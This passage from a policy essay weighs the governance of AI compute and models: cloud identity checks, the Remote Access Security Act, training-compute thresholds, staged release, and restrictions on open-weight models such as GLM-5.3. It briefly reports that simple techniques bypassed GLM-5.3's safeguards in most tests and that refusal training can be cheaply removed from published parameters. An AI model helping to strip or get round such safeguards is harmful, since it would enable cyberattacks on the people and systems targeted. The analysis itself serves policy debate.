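A cloud provider that knows who its customers are can refuse some of them and help police trace others. On January 29, 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring identity checks for foreign customers of American clouds. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) explains that the proposal carried out parts of two executive orders, from January 2021 and October 2023. It targeted foreigners who rent American machines to launch cyberattacks or to train large AI models that could help with such attacks. The requirement would also cover foreign companies that resell American cloud services, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*.

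The proposal has not become law. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as unfinished in March 2025 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and there is no sign that the department has completed it since. President Trump revoked the October 2023 order in January 2025, removing part of the proposal's legal basis.

Critics can reasonably object that identity checks inconvenience honest customers while criminals evade them with false names. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) provides some evidence of such evasion, citing federal investigations which found that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the output of American models. To find out which customers are foreign, a provider would also have to ask all of them, including people who only want to analyse a chess game.

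Supporters reply that other industries, such as banking, already check their customers. Bank checks are useful even when criminals give false names, because the checks add expense and risk for criminals and leave records for investigators. A rule could also exempt small customers. For example, a rule that started at 100,000 GPU-hours would cover training runs as large as Olmo 3's and exempt almost every amateur.

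An exemption that generous would do little about people who run a finished model. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and, by the memory calculation in the sixth section, fits on three H100s, which rent for about $8 an hour. A government can set the limit high and catch only large training projects, or set it low and check nearly everyone. The high limit seems better for amateurs and fits the original concern about training, but it is unlikely to prevent much ordinary crime.

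A milder proposal would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect that a foreign adversary is misusing their machines. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) describes this bill, the Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in June 2026. It would place almost no burden on honest customers, but a provider may hesitate to report a customer who pays well.

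### Limits on renting export-controlled chips

US export controls restrict the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company may be able to rent the same chips in another country. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the Cloud Security Act, called this "simply renting what they can't buy".

The most important attempt to close this gap is a different bill, the Remote Access Security Act. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, it would let the government extend existing export controls to remote use that "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The bill would not itself ban any rental, but the Commerce Department could then require a licence for some rentals, as it does for some sales.

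The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The bill was still going through Congress on July 30, when the law firm Freshfields published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed including several bills on chip sales to China in the year-end defence package. It is unclear whether the Remote Access Security Act is one of them.

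The government's existing powers are less certain. Senator McCormick's office (2025), which supports the bill, says the Commerce Department has no authority to require a licence for remote access. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* similarly concludes that no US export control would restrict providing cloud computing once the department formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule, from January 2025, had tightened controls on advanced chips and added one on the parameters of some closed models. According to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

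The government does, however, have an indirect way to restrict rentals. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, a company may need a licence to send advanced chips to a cloud provider if it knows that the chips will be used to train AI for a business headquartered in China. The same applies to Americans who give the provider technical support. The newer limits on Chinese companies' use of data centres in Southeast Asia, mentioned in the second section, also suggest that the government can restrict some rentals. But Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that in March the Commerce Department withdrew a broader draft rule, which would have required US approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world.

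Cloud companies would bear much of the burden of licensing. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that the bill could seriously disrupt them, because for nearly twenty years they have assumed that renting out computing power is not an export. They might have to investigate who really controls a customer and what the customer is training. Some foreign customers would probably move to non-American clouds to avoid these checks.

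The best answer to this objection is that the bill only gives the department a power, which it could use narrowly. For example, it could require licences only for very large computing jobs run by companies from certain countries. Some supporters think the Senate's version is too narrow. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, published by the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends a broader definition of cloud infrastructure.

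A narrow rule would change nothing for most amateurs, though a hobbyist in China might lose access to American-owned clouds, depending on how the department wrote the rule. It would do little about crime, because it is meant to slow the training of large models by foreign companies and armed forces.

### Rules triggered by training compute

Some laws apply only to AI models trained with more than a certain number of operations, called a compute threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect society as a whole. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 sets its threshold at 10^26 and requires the largest developers to publish safety plans. The US executive order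 of October 2023 also used 10^26 for most models, until Trump revoked it.

The difficulty is that an ability doesn't stay above the threshold for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the same ability needs about six times less training compute each year, so:

compute needed after t years = 10^25 ÷ 6^t

The table also shows what that much compute would cost at the price the Olmo 3 team paid, about $2.6 million per 10^24 operations:

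| Years later | Operations for the same ability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | $26 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^24 | $4.3 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^23 | $720,000 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^21 | $20,000 |

The compute needed to match a given model falls by an estimated factor of six each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained at the compute threshold that triggers the EU's rule with a sixth of that compute after one year and less than 3% after two. The estimate is very uncertain, and at the top of its range the compute needed could fall to 2% of the threshold in a single year.

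A regulator could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but after four years it would have to regulate training runs that cost $20,000. Many university groups and some amateurs can afford that, and most of their models would be harmless.

Some models fall below the threshold from the start. A developer can train a small model on a large one's output, as the s1 team did, or let a weaker model do more reasoning when it answers, as in the MIRI example from the first section. Specialised models may need far less compute still. Pilz and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold. They warn that similar tools could help people design biological weapons.

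A threshold is still a good way to find the models most likely to have new abilities. A developer can estimate the compute before training begins, but nobody can test a model's abilities until at least part of the training is done. The threshold also exempts small developers. One H100 at 40% of its maximum speed would need about 800 years to reach 10^25 operations, so no hobbyist will reach the threshold by accident.

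This is why Pilz and colleagues think overseeing the largest developers can deal with the most severe risks "at least for a time". The tests and incident reports show a government what the newest models can do before many people can build one, which is when the warning is most useful. Regulators can then test smaller models for the abilities that turned out to be dangerous.

A threshold meant to cover only frontier models should rise over time, whereas a regulator keeping track of an old ability would lower it. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, 10^25 operations will cost about $3.5 million in five years, down from $26 million now. Without a higher threshold, the EU's rule would then cover many developers whose models are far from the frontier.

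### Releasing models in stages

A developer can also give defenders some time to prepare by releasing a model to them first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* as the first AI model that could build complete, sophisticated attacks on software by itself. Only trusted security teams were given access, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

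Five months later, Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, judged that GLM-5.3 had comparable skills. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai, had also released it in stages, but in much shorter ones. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models that are best at finding and exploiting flaws.

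Two weeks is enough time to find problems in the model, but rarely enough for everyone else to fix their software. GLM-5.3 also still lacked strong safeguards after the two weeks. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got around its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, so the comparison calls for some caution, but SaferAI had found a similar lack of refusals in the previous version.

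Staged release is mostly voluntary in the United States, despite the government's interventions in June 2026 (see the sixth section).

One objection to staged release is that the developer decides who counts as a trusted defender. Large companies are likely to get access early, while small businesses, hobbyist security researchers and volunteers who maintain widely used free software may have to wait. Early access also gives the developer's chosen partners a commercial advantage. A government could reduce the problem by publishing rules for who qualifies and by sharing what the first users find. Fixing a flaw in shared software protects everyone who installs the fix, including people who never had access to the model. So staged release can help amateurs even while it excludes them, if the delay is reasonably short.

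Staged release does nothing about developers who decline to take part, and it works only until someone publishes a similar model.

### Should governments restrict open-weight models?

The argument for restricting open-weight models is that their release is permanent. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban customers, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI notes that a developer loses these options once it publishes the parameters, because anyone can copy the model and run it privately. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps only a little, since people with the parameters can often reverse that training. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 would cost a few thousand dollars in compute.

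In November 2026, the Republican chairs of that committee and of the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main proposals among its 12 recommendations:

- The United States should build its own open-weight models.
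- It should set a standard for where models come from, and create an "AI bill of materials", which would list the AI components inside a product.
- It should bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.
- It should test Chinese models systematically.

The chairs also want the government to share more information about threats and to punish developers who copy American models illicitly. None of these recommendations has legal force, and those that Smalley lists would not stop an amateur from downloading a Chinese model. Even the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model parameters applied only to closed models. Congress has so far put more effort into promoting American open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would publicise the risks of Chinese open models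 and encourage people to use American ones.

The chairs compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company whose cheap products spread through American phone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace them. A company can often switch models by changing its software, without sending anyone to replace equipment, which weakens the comparison. The chairs estimate that replacing a model can take months, which is expensive but much quicker than the Huawei programme. Their stronger argument is that models are hard to trace, because companies can modify one, rename it and build it into other products.

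Their report also combines two problems that need different solutions. One is dependence on China, including the risk that a model has hidden flaws or that later versions become expensive or unavailable. The other is misuse by anyone who downloads a powerful model. Keeping Chinese models out of federal contracts may reduce the dependence, but it doesn't stop criminals from downloading them. If the United States released an open-weight model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, criminals could use that too.

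The first argument for open models is their low cost. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on hacking tests that both models always solved. Competition between hosts helps keep the price of open models low. The House investigation found that American companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. It concluded that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could compete on price and performance. Without such an alternative, a ban would raise costs more for start-ups and amateurs than for companies that can afford the leading closed models.

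Openness also helps research. Scientists can study an open-weight model's parameters directly, and AISI's staff need that access for some of their safety work. Powerful open models help defenders too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge about GLM-5.3. A small organisation that doesn't qualify for a restricted American model can use an open one to look for flaws in its own systems.

Some of the most prominent warnings come from companies that would gain from restrictions. In August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best available. OpenAI sells access to closed models, which compete with open-weight ones. That doesn't make the warning wrong, and AISI, which doesn't sell AI models, describes the same permanent risk.

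A national ban would have limited effect while developers in other countries keep publishing. Copies of GLM-5.3 are already on computers around the world, and criminals are the least likely to delete them. Its permissive MIT licence also allows others to modify and redistribute it. A government has more influence before a release, when it can ask developers in its own country to test for dangerous abilities and reduce them. Moonshot reportedly did something like this with K3.1 Pro. This also restricts amateurs less than a ban, because they can still use the model's other abilities.
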